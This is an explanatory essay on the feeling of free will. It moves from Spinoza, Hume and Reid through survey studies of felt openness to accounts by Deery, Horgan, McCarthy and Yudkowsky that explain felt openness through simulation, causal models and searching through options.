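# Why people feel they have free will: the experience of choosing, the sense of agency and illusions of control

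## What is the feeling of free will, and why is it a puzzle?

The feeling of free will is a person's experience, when choosing, that more than one option is open and that the choice is up to them. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether this feeling is accurate, and psychologists and neuroscientists have more recently tried to find out what produces it. Having the feeling is different from having free will, and a person might have either one without the other.

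*The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias, 2023) opens with an ordinary case. A woman has a day off and has promised her children a game of soccer. They are waiting outside when her phone buzzes. A colleague who has a big client meeting that day is calling, and the last time he called on her day off, she had to go in. She looks at the two buttons, green to accept and red to decline.

She may feel several things at once. Answering and declining the call both seem possible, and may go on seeming possible even as she chooses. This is felt openness. She also feels that the choice is up to her, that she is its source. When she presses the red button with her thumb, she feels that she is moving her thumb and that the phone goes quiet because of what she did. Psychologists call this feeling of causing and controlling an action, and through it the action's effects, the sense of agency. The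 first two feelings make up the feeling of free will proper, and the sense of agency usually accompanies them.

The feeling that several options are open usually accompanies the sense of agency, but each can occur without the other. If someone is choosing between green and another color, and a child bumps her arm so that her thumb lands on green, she felt that her options were open but has no sense of having selected green herself. Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other" is the reverse case, since only one course seemed open to him but the stand was still his own. *The Phenomenology of Free Will* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2004) reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats Luther's declaration as a model of free action. The sense of agency also differs from a feeling of effort. Wood (2014), in *Hume and the phenomenology of agency*, imagines a doctor's hammer making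 a leg kick. If a weight is strapped to the ankle and the knee is struck again, the kick feels heavier but no more voluntary. An idle movement of a finger feels voluntary even though it takes no effort.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago and the laws of nature together fixed which button the woman would press. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. They generally understand free will as something like the ability to act on one's own desires and reasons without compulsion. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, no one has free will. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to the political movement) are incompatibilists who believe that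 people have free will and that determinism is therefore false.

Physics could not show that the feeling of free will is accurate just by finding that some events have no determining cause. Deery and Nahmias treat indeterminism as only the minimum that a libertarian experience would need to be accurate. An atom that decays at random in a distant star makes determinism false but does not affect the phone call. The indeterminism has to occur at the right time and place, somewhere in the making of the decision. A random event in the nerves of the woman's thumb, after she has decided, would disrupt her movement without changing her decision.

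Suppose a random event in her brain tips the balance towards red. Both options were then open, but it is hard to see how the outcome was up to her. David Hume argued in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that liberty, when opposed to necessity, "is the same thing with chance", and that we cannot blame people for an act that came from nothing lasting in their character. Some libertarians answer that the agent herself, and not any event in her mind or brain, causes a free decision. Showing that determinism is false would not show that agents cause decisions in this way. So a feeling with libertarian content can be wrong either because determinism is true or because determinism is false and the person still lacks the required control.

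### Spinoza, Hume and Reid on the experience

Descartes wrote in 1644, in a passage Wood quotes, that we are so closely aware of our freedom that nothing is more evident to us. Baruch Spinoza disagreed. In a 1674 letter answering objections from someone who sided with Descartes, he imagined a stone that something has pushed through the air. If the stone could think and knew that it was striving to keep moving, it would believe that it was completely free and that it kept going only because it wanted to. Spinoza wrote that human freedom is the same, because people are conscious of their desires but ignorant of what has determined them.

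Spinoza's *Ethics* contains the same claim, with human examples. An infant believes that it wants milk of its own free will. In the most telling example, a drunken man believes that he speaks from a free decision, but when sober wishes he had kept quiet. Spinoza adds that in dreams, too, we seem to speak or keep silent by choice. He thought it absurd to suppose that the mind makes two sorts of decision, one illusory and one free, and concluded that those who believe they act from free decisions "dream with their eyes open".

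Spinoza's stone illustrates how a fully caused being could feel free, so feeling free doesn't prove that a being is uncaused. The example doesn't prove that people are wrong when they feel free. Ignorance of causes also can't fully explain the feeling, because most people know just as little about what drives their digestion, and nobody feels that they digest freely. The stone is also aware of a wish, but Spinoza doesn't explain why knowing a wish and not its causes should give a positive impression of open options, rather than no impression about causes at all.

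Hume proposed an explanation in a note to the same section of the *Enquiry*. He thought the necessity of an action lies in the mind of whoever considers it. We have seen similar actions follow similar motives many times, so our thought passes from the motive to the action by habit. We make such inferences with some confidence when we reflect on human conduct, but when we act ourselves we often feel no pull toward the inference, only "a certain looseness or indifference", and we take this feeling as evidence that the will has no cause.

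He then describes how we respond when somebody denies that we are free. We test this and find that the will seems to move easily in every direction, forming a faint image of the act we did not choose. We persuade ourselves that we could have completed that act too. If our opponent denies it, we try again, and this time we do it. But we overlook our new motive on the second trial, the wish to show our liberty. If the woman with the phone picks up the next call to prove that she could have answered the last one, she shows what she does when she has something to prove, which was not her situation during the first call.

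Hume called the experience of liberty "a false sensation or seeming experience", and his readers disagree about what he meant by false. Annette Baier took him to mean that the agent's whole point of view is self-deceiving. Wood argues that the looseness we feel is a real feature of acting and that the falsehood lies in what people read into it. Hume's wording favours Wood, since he says that we feel our actions to be subject to our will but only "imagine we feel" that the will is subject to nothing. Wood's reading also helps with an objection from Barry Stroud, who asked why we should lose the feeling of being determined when we act, given that we know our own habits as well as anyone's. A man who walks to the kitchen for coffee can infer that his desire for coffee took him there, but while he is absorbed in walking he does not make the inference, and his steps do not feel forced. Either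 way, Hume thought that everyone "who is not a prisoner and in chains" has a liberty worth having, the power to act or not act as one wills.

In *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788), Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, instead made our natural conviction that we act freely the first of his three main arguments that we do. Reid argues that we deliberate about doing something only if we are convinced that it is in our power, and that the same conviction is involved in making a resolution, giving a promise and blaming ourselves. Some defenders of necessity had conceded that nobody can live by their doctrine, and had called our natural sense of freedom deceptive. Reid replied that if one natural faculty deceives us, we have no reason to trust the others, including the one that supposedly detected the deception. He therefore placed the burden of proof on those who deny that we are free.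 Similarly, if a philosopher claimed that your friends were mindless machines, you could reasonably go on believing otherwise until he proved it, even if you had no counterargument.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* explains that Reid thought we are conscious only of exerting our power, not of the power itself, and that belief in the power comes naturally with the exertion. This makes him harder to refute than Descartes, because an opponent who looks inward and finds no such power has not contradicted him. His argument is weaker against a compatibilist, who can agree that deliberation assumes that either act would follow if one chose it. Reid needs to show that we also have power over the choosing itself, and the article acknowledges that some of his examples support only power over actions. Placing the burden of proof on his opponents also helps him only until somebody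 produces good evidence of how the conviction arises and where it goes wrong.

### Four difficulties

These arguments run together four problems, and a solution to any one of them could leave the rest standing.

It is hard to say what the feeling of free will is. Nahmias and colleagues complain that when philosophers describe their own experience, they find what their theories predict. Timothy O'Connor, a libertarian, finds that he produces his decisions in view of his reasons, without the reasons causing him to act. Dennett, a compatibilist, finds that his decisions come to him from a source he can't identify: "We do not witness it being made; we witness its arrival." Libertarians also tend to examine close calls, in which the reasons are nearly balanced and either choice seems possible, while compatibilists tend to examine decisions in which deliberation has left one clear winner. Writers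 in both camps tend to assume that everyone else's experience matches their own. In the early eighteenth century, the sceptic Anthony Collins asked why a plain fact that everybody feels should need "so much philosophy" (quoted in Arıkan, 2016, *Experience and Free Will*). Researchers have since surveyed people who are not philosophers, and the results so far are mixed.

Another question is whether the experience is accurate, or "veridical", meaning that it presents things as they are. To answer that, we first have to describe what it presents. If the woman's experience presents only that she will answer if she decides to, determinism doesn't threaten its accuracy. But if it presents her choice as undetermined, and her choice is in fact determined, the experience is an illusion. Deery and Nahmias point out that people would be under this illusion at almost every waking moment. Anyone who concludes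 that the experience is an illusion needs an error theory, an explanation of why people have the mistaken impression.

Arıkan thinks that both sides have assumed too much, and that the bare experience of acting carries no information about whether determinism is true. If people could feel that their voluntary acts were undetermined, they should also be able to feel that their breathing is determined, but they feel no such thing when they attend to it. On this view, freedom is an interpretation that people add to the experience from their background beliefs. The breathing comparison is a good objection to the claim that people perceive an absence of causes. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people feel their options are open, since a person might feel that two options are available without feeling anything about causes. Arıkan answers that this feeling does not settle whether the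 person could have acted otherwise under exactly the same inner and outer conditions. That seems right, but it limits what the feeling can prove without showing that people do not have it.

A third problem, for psychology and neuroscience, is what produces the feeling. Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of decisions bear on it, as does research on how the brain distinguishes movements it causes from movements with other causes. Finding a mechanism would not by itself show that the feeling is an illusion, since vision also has a mechanism and people mostly see what is there. The feeling would be in doubt if the mechanism produced it just the same whether or not the person was in control, which is what Spinoza believed about the drunkard.

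Even if we knew exactly how neurons produce the feeling of free will, we could still ask why the process feels like anything. The body regulates its blood pressure without any accompanying experience, and the brain could conceivably keep track of its own actions in the same way. This is an instance of what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. The problem arises equally for pain and the experience of the colour red, so it is not a special objection to free will.

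### Experience or judgement

All of this assumes that there is an experience to describe and explain, which some philosophers doubt. According to Deery and Nahmias, Dennett and Peter Carruthers have both defended versions of the view that so-called experiences of agency are really judgements about oneself. On this view, the woman sees her thumb go down on red, knows what she wanted, and concludes that she made a decision that makes sense of both, much as she would explain somebody else's behaviour. That decision then becomes part of the ongoing story she tells about her life. Dennett holds that people insert decisions where their theory of themselves requires them, without having observed themselves making any.

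Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie replied in 2007 that self-narrative cannot fully explain the sense of agency. They accept that it plays a part in people's judgements about what they have done, but they trace the more basic experience of acting to the systems that control movement. Ordinary life gives them some support, since people tie their shoelaces with a sense of doing it and no apparent need to work out who is responsible. But when someone says "I decided to stay home" after a long and half-forgotten deliberation, the statement can look very much like a reconstruction.

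Even those who accept that there is an experience of free will disagree about how much it includes. Some philosophers compare it to a tickle or an itch, which on one view is not about anything and so cannot be accurate or inaccurate. Others compare it to perception. Someone looking at an apple might see an apple, or might see only something red and round and judge it to be an apple. Similarly, a person might experience herself as acting freely, or might experience only that she is acting and judge that she is acting freely. The answer may differ for different parts of the feeling. The sense of moving one's own thumb is a good candidate for plain experience, while the conviction that the choice was ultimately up to oneself looks much more like something a person could have been taught.

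## Does the feeling itself say that determinism is false?

Philosophers who introspect on this question disagree about what they find. John Searle wrote in 1984 that anyone who attends closely to an ordinary action will sense that he could be doing something else at that moment, "all other conditions remaining the same". C. A. Campbell, a libertarian about free will, reported in 1951 that he could not help believing it was up to him, "here and now, quite absolutely", which of two open possibilities he adopted. Timothy O'Connor reports feeling that he could have decided differently "in an unconditional sense". *Phenomenal Abilities* (Deery, Bedke and Nichols, 2013) quotes all three as describing an experience that would be inaccurate if determinism were true.

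In 1865, John Stuart Mill considered what he would be aware of if he decided not to murder someone. He thought he would be aware only that he could have chosen murder if he had wanted to "with a desire stronger than my horror of murder". Mill thought that whenever we picture ourselves acting otherwise, we also imagine an earlier difference. We imagine that we knew something we did not know, or wanted something more or less than we did. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum agreed in 1952 that we feel only that we could act on our strongest desire, and that we would have acted differently if another motive had prevailed. That experience can be accurate even if determinism is true.

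Murder suits Mill's argument because most people would have to change a great deal before they chose it. Someone hesitating between chocolate and vanilla ice cream does not obviously imagine a change in her tastes. Mill and Grünbaum also describe people looking back on a choice, while Searle and Campbell describe people in the middle of one, so both sides might be right about different moments. People's reports of the experience also don't always fit their theories. Deery (2014), in *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?*, points out that the compatibilist Keith Lehrer thought the incompatibilist "accurately describes what I find by introspecting". Lehrer added that he could not believe others found anything different, but Mill evidently did.

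### Asking people who are not philosophers

Nahmias and colleagues put this question to 96 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined having made a tough decision between two alternatives, recalling a recent one of their own if that helped, and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". They then picked the statement that best described what they had in mind. Most (62%) chose Mill's answer, that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Another 35% chose Searle's, that they could have chosen otherwise even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same. The remaining 3% said that neither statement fitted.

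A smaller survey tested a remark by the philosopher J. L. Austin. He insisted that when he misses a short putt and says he could have holed it, he means that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. Of 33 people, 24% agreed with him and 43% said that something would have had to be different. Another 24% took the remark to mean that they sometimes make such putts and sometimes miss.

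The team also asked twelve people to think aloud while choosing one of three apartments. They said things like "Hardwood floors — I like that", and nobody mentioned a self that settled an otherwise undetermined choice. This is weak evidence that people have no such experience because, as the researchers suggest, it may be too normal to notice.

Deery and colleagues criticized the main survey on several grounds. It told students to think "I could have chosen otherwise", so some may have remembered a decision that had not felt open at the time. It relied on memory, and students may not have understood how much "exactly the same" covers. Asking about a tough decision also invites answers like Luther's "I can do no other". Someone who says that only new reasons could have changed his mind may be expressing commitment, while still feeling that the choice was up to him. Nahmias and colleagues add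 that libertarians could reply that the "something" that had to be different might have been something the students thought they controlled, such as the weight they gave to a reason.

Deery and colleagues recruited people for three studies through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays users for small tasks. Participants faced or imagined a simple choice, and most of them rated their agreement that it felt as if they could take either option, on a scale from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely). One group instead rated whether they could have chosen differently in the past, and a control group rated a statement about uncertainty. Most people answered 5 or higher, and only they continued.

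In the training, they then learned about determinism under the unfamiliar name "causal completeness". Causal completeness means that if we could replay the past up to May 18, 1980, Mount St Helens would erupt again. It also means that if we could replay the past up to Barack Obama's choice of a running mate, including everything in his mind, he would pick Joe Biden again.

Two true-or-false questions checked that participants had understood. One asked whether, according to causal completeness, the volcano would have erupted even without the earthquake that caused it to. This identified people who confused determinism with fatalism, the idea that an outcome will come about whatever happens beforehand. The other asked whether the events leading up to Obama's future decision to drink soda would mean that he had to choose soda. Anyone who answered wrongly received an explanation and a similar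 question, and anyone who failed again did not continue. The rest rated a statement that their earlier answer conflicted with causal completeness.

| Study and choice | People who answered | Mean agreement that there is a conflict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined sled ride, about to go left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| 1: the same ride, imagined as long past | 45 | 5.24 |
| 2: imagined gift of $0.50 to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
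| 2: real gift to one of the same two charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| 2: real gift to a tree charity or a childhood cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
| 3: real choice between two buttons, one of which pays 5 cents | 41 | 5.34 |
| 3: the same buttons, but a question about uncertainty | 38 | 2.66 |

The studies began with 84, 155 and 106 recruits, and every mean differs significantly from the scale's midpoint of 4. In the last row, participants first agreed that they did not know for sure which button paid the bonus. The researchers then asked them whether, if causal completeness is true, they had known all along. Most disagreed, so they were not simply agreeing with any statement that set determinism against their experience. Ratings for the two sled rides did not differ significantly, which counts against the idea that people are incompatibilists while choosing but compatibilists in retrospect.

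### How much the answers show

The statement in study 2 began with "even though", which might have nudged people towards agreeing, but the mean was still 5.34 when study 3 dropped the phrase. A more serious worry is that the training described determined events as ones that "had to happen", and studies 2 and 3 then asked whether participants "couldn't really have chosen differently". People could agree by applying the definition, without consulting their experience. The researchers reply that study 1 used other words and found the same pattern. Study 1 did ask one group whether there would be "something mistaken about how that decision felt", which was the most direct question about the experience. But it produced the weakest result, with a mean less than one point above the midpoint in a group of only 27 people.

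Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2026), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, object that the control tested the wrong kind of ignorance. Some compatibilists think an option feels open when we do not yet know whether we will take it. J. J. C. Smart gave the example of a plate that falls without breaking. If we say it could have broken, we mean only that, for all we knew as it fell, it would break. On this view, a chooser is uncertain which button she will press, but participants in the control were asked about which button would pay. The mean of 2.66 therefore doesn't count against Smart's view.

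They also doubt that two true-or-false questions can establish understanding. Participants had a second try at each question, so someone who guessed throughout would pass both with a probability of 9/16, or about 56%. Only about 6% failed, so few can have been guessing, but people with a subtler misunderstanding could still pass. Honma and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadelhoffer, Murray and Murry in which people who had passed a comprehension check rated four statements that expressed a particular confusion. About 95% agreed with at least one statement when the confusion was fatalism, and about as many did when it was the idea that determinism makes our beliefs and desires powerless. It is easy to agree with one statement out of four, but the figures are still high.

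The 2013 data give some reason to doubt that confusion produced the incompatibilist answers. In the imagined charity choice, people who needed correction averaged 4.82, and those who understood at once averaged 5.96. The button choice showed a similar gap, 4.25 against 5.60, which just missed statistical significance. If confusion were responsible, the people who were confused at first should have scored higher. These groups had only twelve and eight people, though, and the other conditions showed no such difference.

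Neither research team compared cultures. In 2026, Honma and colleagues still relied on these two sets of surveys for direct evidence about how other people experience deliberation. Deery and Nahmias, who led the rival surveys, wrote together in 2023 that the evidence "appears to cut both ways". Both teams asked only about felt openness, so they did not test whether people feel that a choice is up to them in a way that determinism would rule out. The 2013 studies are good evidence that many people judge that felt openness conflicts with determinism once they have learned what determinism is. They are weaker evidence about the feeling before the lesson, because the lesson may have changed how participants remembered their choice. People may also differ, as the split among the students suggests.

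### Torn and confident choices

The students thought about hard decisions, while most of the online participants faced trivial ones, so the kind of choice might explain the different results. Some libertarians not only favour close calls as examples but also limit free will to cases of inner conflict. According to Honma and colleagues, Campbell held that free will operates only when what we think is our duty conflicts with our strongest desire. Peter van Inwagen also restricts it to serious conflicts, such as those between values that can't be measured on a common scale, and accepts that we therefore exercise free will rarely. Dennett thinks this conclusion is implausible enough to discredit the argument for it.

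The older psychological evidence that Nahmias and colleagues collected suggests that people feel freer when they are confident. In a study published in 1927, Honoria Wells and five other trained observers learned the tastes of eight liquids and then chose between two at a time over hundreds of trials. After each choice, they described everything they had noticed. When the two liquids were about equally pleasant or unpleasant, the observers reported discomfort and confusion, and one described "a great feeling of impotence". They felt more in control when they knew what they wanted. In 1988 Malcolm Westcott published surveys of how free people felt in seven kinds of situation. Taking steps towards a long-term goal was among the highest rated, and deciding between two important and apparently equal options came last.

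Asking how free a situation feels conflates openness with control. Someone torn between two job offers may feel strongly that both are open but have little sense of controlling the outcome. Westcott's result therefore counts against treating torn choices as the model of feeling free, but it does not show that openness is less vivid in them. The balance of reasons also does not explain why the two surveys disagreed. When Deery and colleagues offered a choice between giving to trees and giving to children with cancer, 90% of participants gave to the children. That choice was lopsided for most of them, yet it produced the highest mean in the table.

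### Whether the experience is detailed enough

Shaun Nichols, a co-author of the 2013 studies, had argued a year earlier that the experience is too "anemic" for determinism alone to make it inaccurate, and Deery and Nahmias point to a similar suggestion by Tim Bayne. On this sparse view, we experience only action, control and perhaps effort. We add the idea of choosing differently in exactly the same conditions when we think about the experience, often because we heard the idea from a philosopher or read it in a questionnaire. Honma and colleagues compare describing deliberation to describing coffee. Almost anyone can tell coffee from apple juice, but few people without training can describe its flavour in detail.

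If the sparse view is right, both Mill and Searle described more than the experience contains. Deery and colleagues reply that people's judgements about their experience are at least some evidence of what it is like, unless we have reason to think that people systematically misread it. An experience can also conflict with determinism without including anything about causes or laws. Similarly, someone who sees that a room is completely empty sees something incompatible with a cat being there, even if she never thought about cats. Deery suggests that we experience the openness of the future, which the philosopher John Fischer likened to a garden of forking paths. If several paths really do seem to lead on from the same present, the experience is inaccurate if determinism is true. A defender of the sparse view has to say that thought supplies the paths too, and it is hard to see how introspection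 alone could settle whether it does.

### Horgan on the limits of introspection

In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, Horgan accepts that when he raises his hand, he feels that he is the source of the movement and that he could have refrained. But he denies that we can tell by looking inward whether determinism would make this feeling inaccurate. Some features of experience are obvious, such as a shade of red, but others are easy to miss. Most people never notice that most of their visual field is out of focus, and Horgan thinks the answer about determinism is hidden in a similar way.

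He offers two explanations of why the feeling still seems to conflict with determinism. One is that people confuse not experiencing their behaviour as caused by earlier states with experiencing it as not caused by them. These are different, just as not seeing who sent a letter is different from seeing that nobody sent it. Nichols, as Deery reports, objects that we don't experience the causes of our headaches either, yet we don't conclude that headaches are undetermined.

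Horgan's work suggests an answer. When a sudden pain makes us wince, we experience the movement as caused by the pain and bound to happen, not as an action. When we act, even when we hand our wallet to a gunman, we feel that we could refrain. We cannot experience one movement in both ways at once, so it is easy to infer that no movement could be both an action and the effect of earlier states. We aren't tempted to make this mistake about headaches, because we never feel that we could refrain from having one. But this answer relies on a positive feeling that we could refrain, and a libertarian can say that this feeling conflicts with determinism.

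Horgan's other explanation is that our standards for calling an act free shift with the context. The meaning of "can" shifts in the same way. David Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish in the sense that he, unlike an ape, had the right larynx and nervous system, but not in the sense needed to work as an interpreter in Helsinki. Horgan argues that merely asking about determinism raises the standards for freedom so high that no determined act could meet them, and that we don't notice the change. If he is right, the training in the 2013 studies, which was supposed to make people's answers reliable, helped to produce those answers.

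Deery replies with a case from Harry Frankfurt. A hidden neurosurgeon stands ready to make Jones choose to kill Smith if Jones is about to choose anything else, but Jones chooses to do it on his own. We can doubt whether Jones acted freely even though no one has mentioned determinism. But this is not an everyday context, so Horgan could say that the example raises the standards too.

Horgan also appeals to evolution. A bear benefits from registering that it can reach for the berries on a bush but cannot influence a boulder rolling towards it. It can track that difference in a deterministic world, so an experience that required indeterminism would give it no further advantage. Horgan seems right about the advantage, but natural selection can produce an experience that presents more than the animal needs. According to Honma and colleagues, Horgan later gave up part of his position. He now accepts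 that we experience our actions as not caused by any state we are aware of, but thinks we mistake this for experiencing them as not caused by any state at all.

### Deery's two kinds of content

Experiences of colour may present objects as having a quality they lack. David Chalmers argues that when we look at a red apple, redness seems to be a simple quality spread over its surface. Physics gives us no reason to think that apples have any such quality. If experiences of colour were accurate only when objects had it, they would all be illusions, and seeing a red apple would be no more accurate about colour than hallucinating one. Chalmers therefore distinguishes two contents in the same experience. The perfect content is accurate only if the apple has the simple quality, while the ordinary content is accurate if the apple has whatever property normally causes experiences of red.

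Deery applies this to choice. He grants, for the sake of argument, that we experience a libertarian freedom, so the perfect content of that experience is inaccurate under determinism. The experience also has an ordinary content, which is accurate if the situation has the properties normally present when people feel free to do otherwise. Suppose you wake in the night and feel free to switch on the light or lie still. On another night you feel exactly the same, but a drug has paralysed you without your knowledge. Under determinism, both experiences are equally inaccurate by the libertarian standard, but only the second is inaccurate by the ordinary one.

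The distinction between the two nights is useful, but the ordinary content is accurate in normal cases almost by definition, because the standard is whatever normally accompanies the feeling. Deery acknowledges that this content does not capture how things seem to us, and he leaves it to later work to say how well the normal properties fill the role of libertarian freedom. If determinism is true, the future is still not open in the way it feels.

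### Whether the feeling is evidence

O'Connor argues, much as Reid did, that we should trust the experience unless we have strong reasons to doubt it. Deery and colleagues found that participants described their experience as incompatible with determinism, as a libertarian would hope, but the researchers do not take these reports as evidence that people's choices are undetermined.

Deery urges caution because people's beliefs may shape the experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who know they are equal. Susceptibility to the illusion seems to depend on whether people grew up among right-angled buildings, which suggests that background assumptions affect what they see. If a background belief that choices are undetermined shapes felt openness in the same way, a libertarian who cites the feeling in support of the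 belief is arguing in a circle. Deery concedes that nobody has definitive evidence that this happens in the experience of choosing. In later work, which Deery and Nahmias describe, he instead traces felt openness to the way people simulate their options while leaving out the causes of their own choice.

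## Why would a determined chooser see its options as open?

Suppose a driver has two ways home from work. The bridge takes 30 minutes, the ring road takes 40, and all she wants is to get home soon. Suppose also that determinism is true, and that her wish and the traffic guarantee that she will take the bridge, as she always does. She still has to work out how long each route would take, and while she is doing so, the ring road seems as open to her as the bridge, even though she was never going to take it.

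In *Dissolving the Question*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked his readers, as a homework problem, to describe step by step the mental procedure that gives people their intuitions about free will, rather than argue about whether they have it. He argues that a proof that free will is impossible would leave people feeling as free as before, without explaining why they feel that way. He also criticizes the suggestion that our ancestors did better if they believed in free will, because at most it would explain why the brain produces an illusion, but not how.

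### Simulating the future

Deery's answer, as he and Nahmias describe it, has two parts. One comes from the psychologist Martin Seligman and three colleagues, who argued in 2013 that people guide their actions by simulating possible futures, which they call prospection. Each simulation has the conditional form "in these circumstances, this action will lead to that outcome with a certain probability." The driver has one simulation for the bridge and another for the ring road. If the bridge takes her 35 minutes one evening, she notices the difference and adjusts what she expects next time.

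People are unaware of most of these simulations, since tracking them all would be inefficient. Seligman and colleagues think the simulations become conscious when values conflict and have no common measure. If the ring road passes her mother's house, the driver has to weigh ten minutes against a visit. The feelings that go with each imagined evening give her brain a common scale, and she becomes aware of what the researchers call a "branching array of evaluative prospects". When only minutes are at stake, she may hardly notice comparing the routes. This might explain why libertarians find openness so vivid in torn decisions.

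Simulation alone doesn't explain why both futures seem open. Someone can imagine two endings to a film she has already seen, while knowing perfectly well which one is coming. Deery finds the missing part in causal modelling. In a causal model, each event is a variable, and arrows show which variables affect which. To find out whether one thing affects another, you change the first and see whether the second changes with it. A simple model of the drive home looks like this:

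her wish to be home soon → the route she takes → the time she gets home

A variable in a causal model is exogenous if its value comes from outside the model, rather than from causes the model includes. The philosopher Jenann Ismael argued in 2013 that when we deliberate, we detach our choice from its causes and treat it as exogenous. A driver choosing between two routes, for example, sets the route in her model to "bridge" and gets a travel time of 30 minutes, then sets it to "ring road" and gets 40. While she does this, she ignores the causal arrow from her wish to her route.

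She has a good reason to ignore the arrow. Suppose she kept it and asked how long the drive would take if she took the ring road. Someone with her wishes takes the ring road only when the bridge is blocked, so she would have to imagine an evening when the bridge is blocked and everyone else is on the ring road too. She might estimate an hour. That could be about right for the evenings when she does take the ring road, but she wants to know how long the drive would be if she took it tonight, and the answer is 40 minutes. Even a determined chooser has to treat its choice as though nothing had settled it to get the right answer.

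A person choosing a route uses a model that leaves out the causes of her choice. When someone tells her about determinism, she turns to a wider model that includes those causes and allows only one route. Deery suggests that the people who saw a conflict with determinism in the 2013 surveys were trying to hold both models in mind and felt that one must be wrong. Ismael thinks the models conflict no more than close-up and distant views of a building do. That seems right, because leaving out the causes of a choice is not the same as denying that it has any.

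Deery adds that the options feel open in an unusually strong way. Ordinarily, an option is open for all you know if nothing you know rules it out. The driver knows that she hates wasting time, that she has always taken the bridge, and perhaps that all her choices have causes, but she uses none of this while she compares the routes. So more seems possible to her than if she considered everything she knows. Deery calls this "rich" epistemic possibility. Spinoza similarly thought that people feel free because they are ignorant of the causes of their desires, but Deery's chooser leaves the causes out even when she knows them.

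Deery disagrees here with Horgan, who thinks that the experience itself doesn't suggest an undetermined future and that people misinterpret it when they start to philosophize. Deery thinks the experience does suggest this, because of how the brain generates it. He also holds that the experience is accurate even if determinism is true, since the possibilities depend only on what the chooser is taking into account. To keep both claims, he has to say that the experience suggests an undetermined future without presenting one. The distinction is subtle, and a libertarian could fairly ask how anyone would detect it by introspection.

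The account doesn't show that the driver's choice is determined. If her choice were undetermined, she would still have to set the route by hand to compare the results, and she would presumably feel the same. So if Deery and Ismael are right, felt openness is not evidence for or against determinism. Deery and Nahmias cite work suggesting that people use models of this sort when they think about causes. Stronger evidence for the account would be a finding that people stop feeling that their options are open when they attend to the causes of a choice while making it.

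### Searching through the options

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits choosing into two stages. The chooser works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then picks the action with the result it prefers. McCarthy writes Result for the situation that an action would produce. For the driver, the opening stage gives:

- Result(bridge, tonight) = home in 30 minutes
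- Result(ring road, tonight) = home in 40 minutes

These lines don't settle what she will do. They describe one evening with two branches, and McCarthy therefore calls this part of the theory nondeterministic. He then adds a rule for choosing:

- Choose(bridge, ring road, tonight) = bridge, if she prefers Result(bridge, tonight) to Result(ring road, tonight); otherwise, ring road

If she does whatever this rule selects and prefers to be home sooner, she will take the bridge. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can take an action that leaves him with $2 million or one that leaves him with $1 million, and who always prefers to be richer. John's choice is easy to predict, but he reaches it using a description in which both actions are available. McCarthy traces the sensation of free will to this process, because people can introspect on the stage at which they have identified their choices.

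Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, examines how a chooser arrives at its list of options, starting with some of the earliest planning programs in artificial intelligence. Such a program marks every situation that a single action would bring about from the present one, then repeats the step from each marked situation until it has marked the goal. If one situation is reachable and a second is reachable from it, the second is reachable too. In Yudkowsky's example, a driver who can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can get from San Jose to Berkeley.

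A planning procedure has to label the available actions "reachable" from the start, or it would have nothing to search. For example, you can break a window because you can throw a rock, and throwing a rock is simply something you can do. Yudkowsky proposes that the human brain has an instinctive planning procedure that also tracks what is reachable, and that we experience the label "reachable" as the feeling "I can get there."

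A planner also needs to rule things out. Each domino covers one light square and one dark square of a chequered board, so dominoes cannot cover a board with more squares of one colour than the other. Anyone who sees this can dismiss every arrangement at once as impossible. Yudkowsky thinks people who hear that the world is deterministic take this to mean that all actions except one are impossible in the same way. The driver then classes the ring road as both reachable and impossible, and naturally supposes that one of these is a mistake.

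He thinks both are correct because they answer different questions. The ring road is reachable because she would end up on it if she chose it, but it is impossible that she will end up on it because she is not going to choose it. Yudkowsky similarly says that he could jump off a cliff if he wanted to, though it may be physically impossible that he will ever want to. People miss this because they mistake features of their own thinking for features of the world. For example, a coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, and the even chance people give to heads reflects only their own uncertainty.

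Yudkowsky argues that a determined driver can't skip the comparison and go straight to the bridge, because no one can write a decision procedure that simply produces the only output it could have produced. Until she has compared 30 with 40, she has no way of knowing that the bridge is the output.

McCarthy denies free will, in his simple sense, to any program that only looks up its moves, so his definition depends on what happens inside the chooser and not just on what it does. The usual program for noughts and crosses considers its possible moves, but the game has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each one. That program would play the same way without considering alternatives. Ken Thompson built chess programs that work like this when five or fewer pieces remain.

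McCarthy notes that practice often replaces the comparison of consequences with an automatic response. After a year of commuting, the driver may turn towards the bridge without thinking about the ring road. Someone must have compared the routes at some point, but not necessarily on this trip. The option-search account therefore explains felt openness best when people are deliberating, and it needs something more to cover habits.

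Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought that he had redescribed ignorance. One wrote that a person who knew no astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning astronomy, he could still insist that Mars could be anywhere if it wanted to, but this would mean only that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. Unlike Mars, which does not compare possible positions and then occupy the best one, the driver compares routes, and her comparison is part of what puts her on the bridge. If the ring road took 20 minutes tonight, the same procedure would put her on the ring road. Yudkowsky replied that choosing "does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently", and another reader answered that this was a matter of definition. Whether we have free will may be a matter of definition, but explaining the feeling requires only the difference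 between the driver and Mars.

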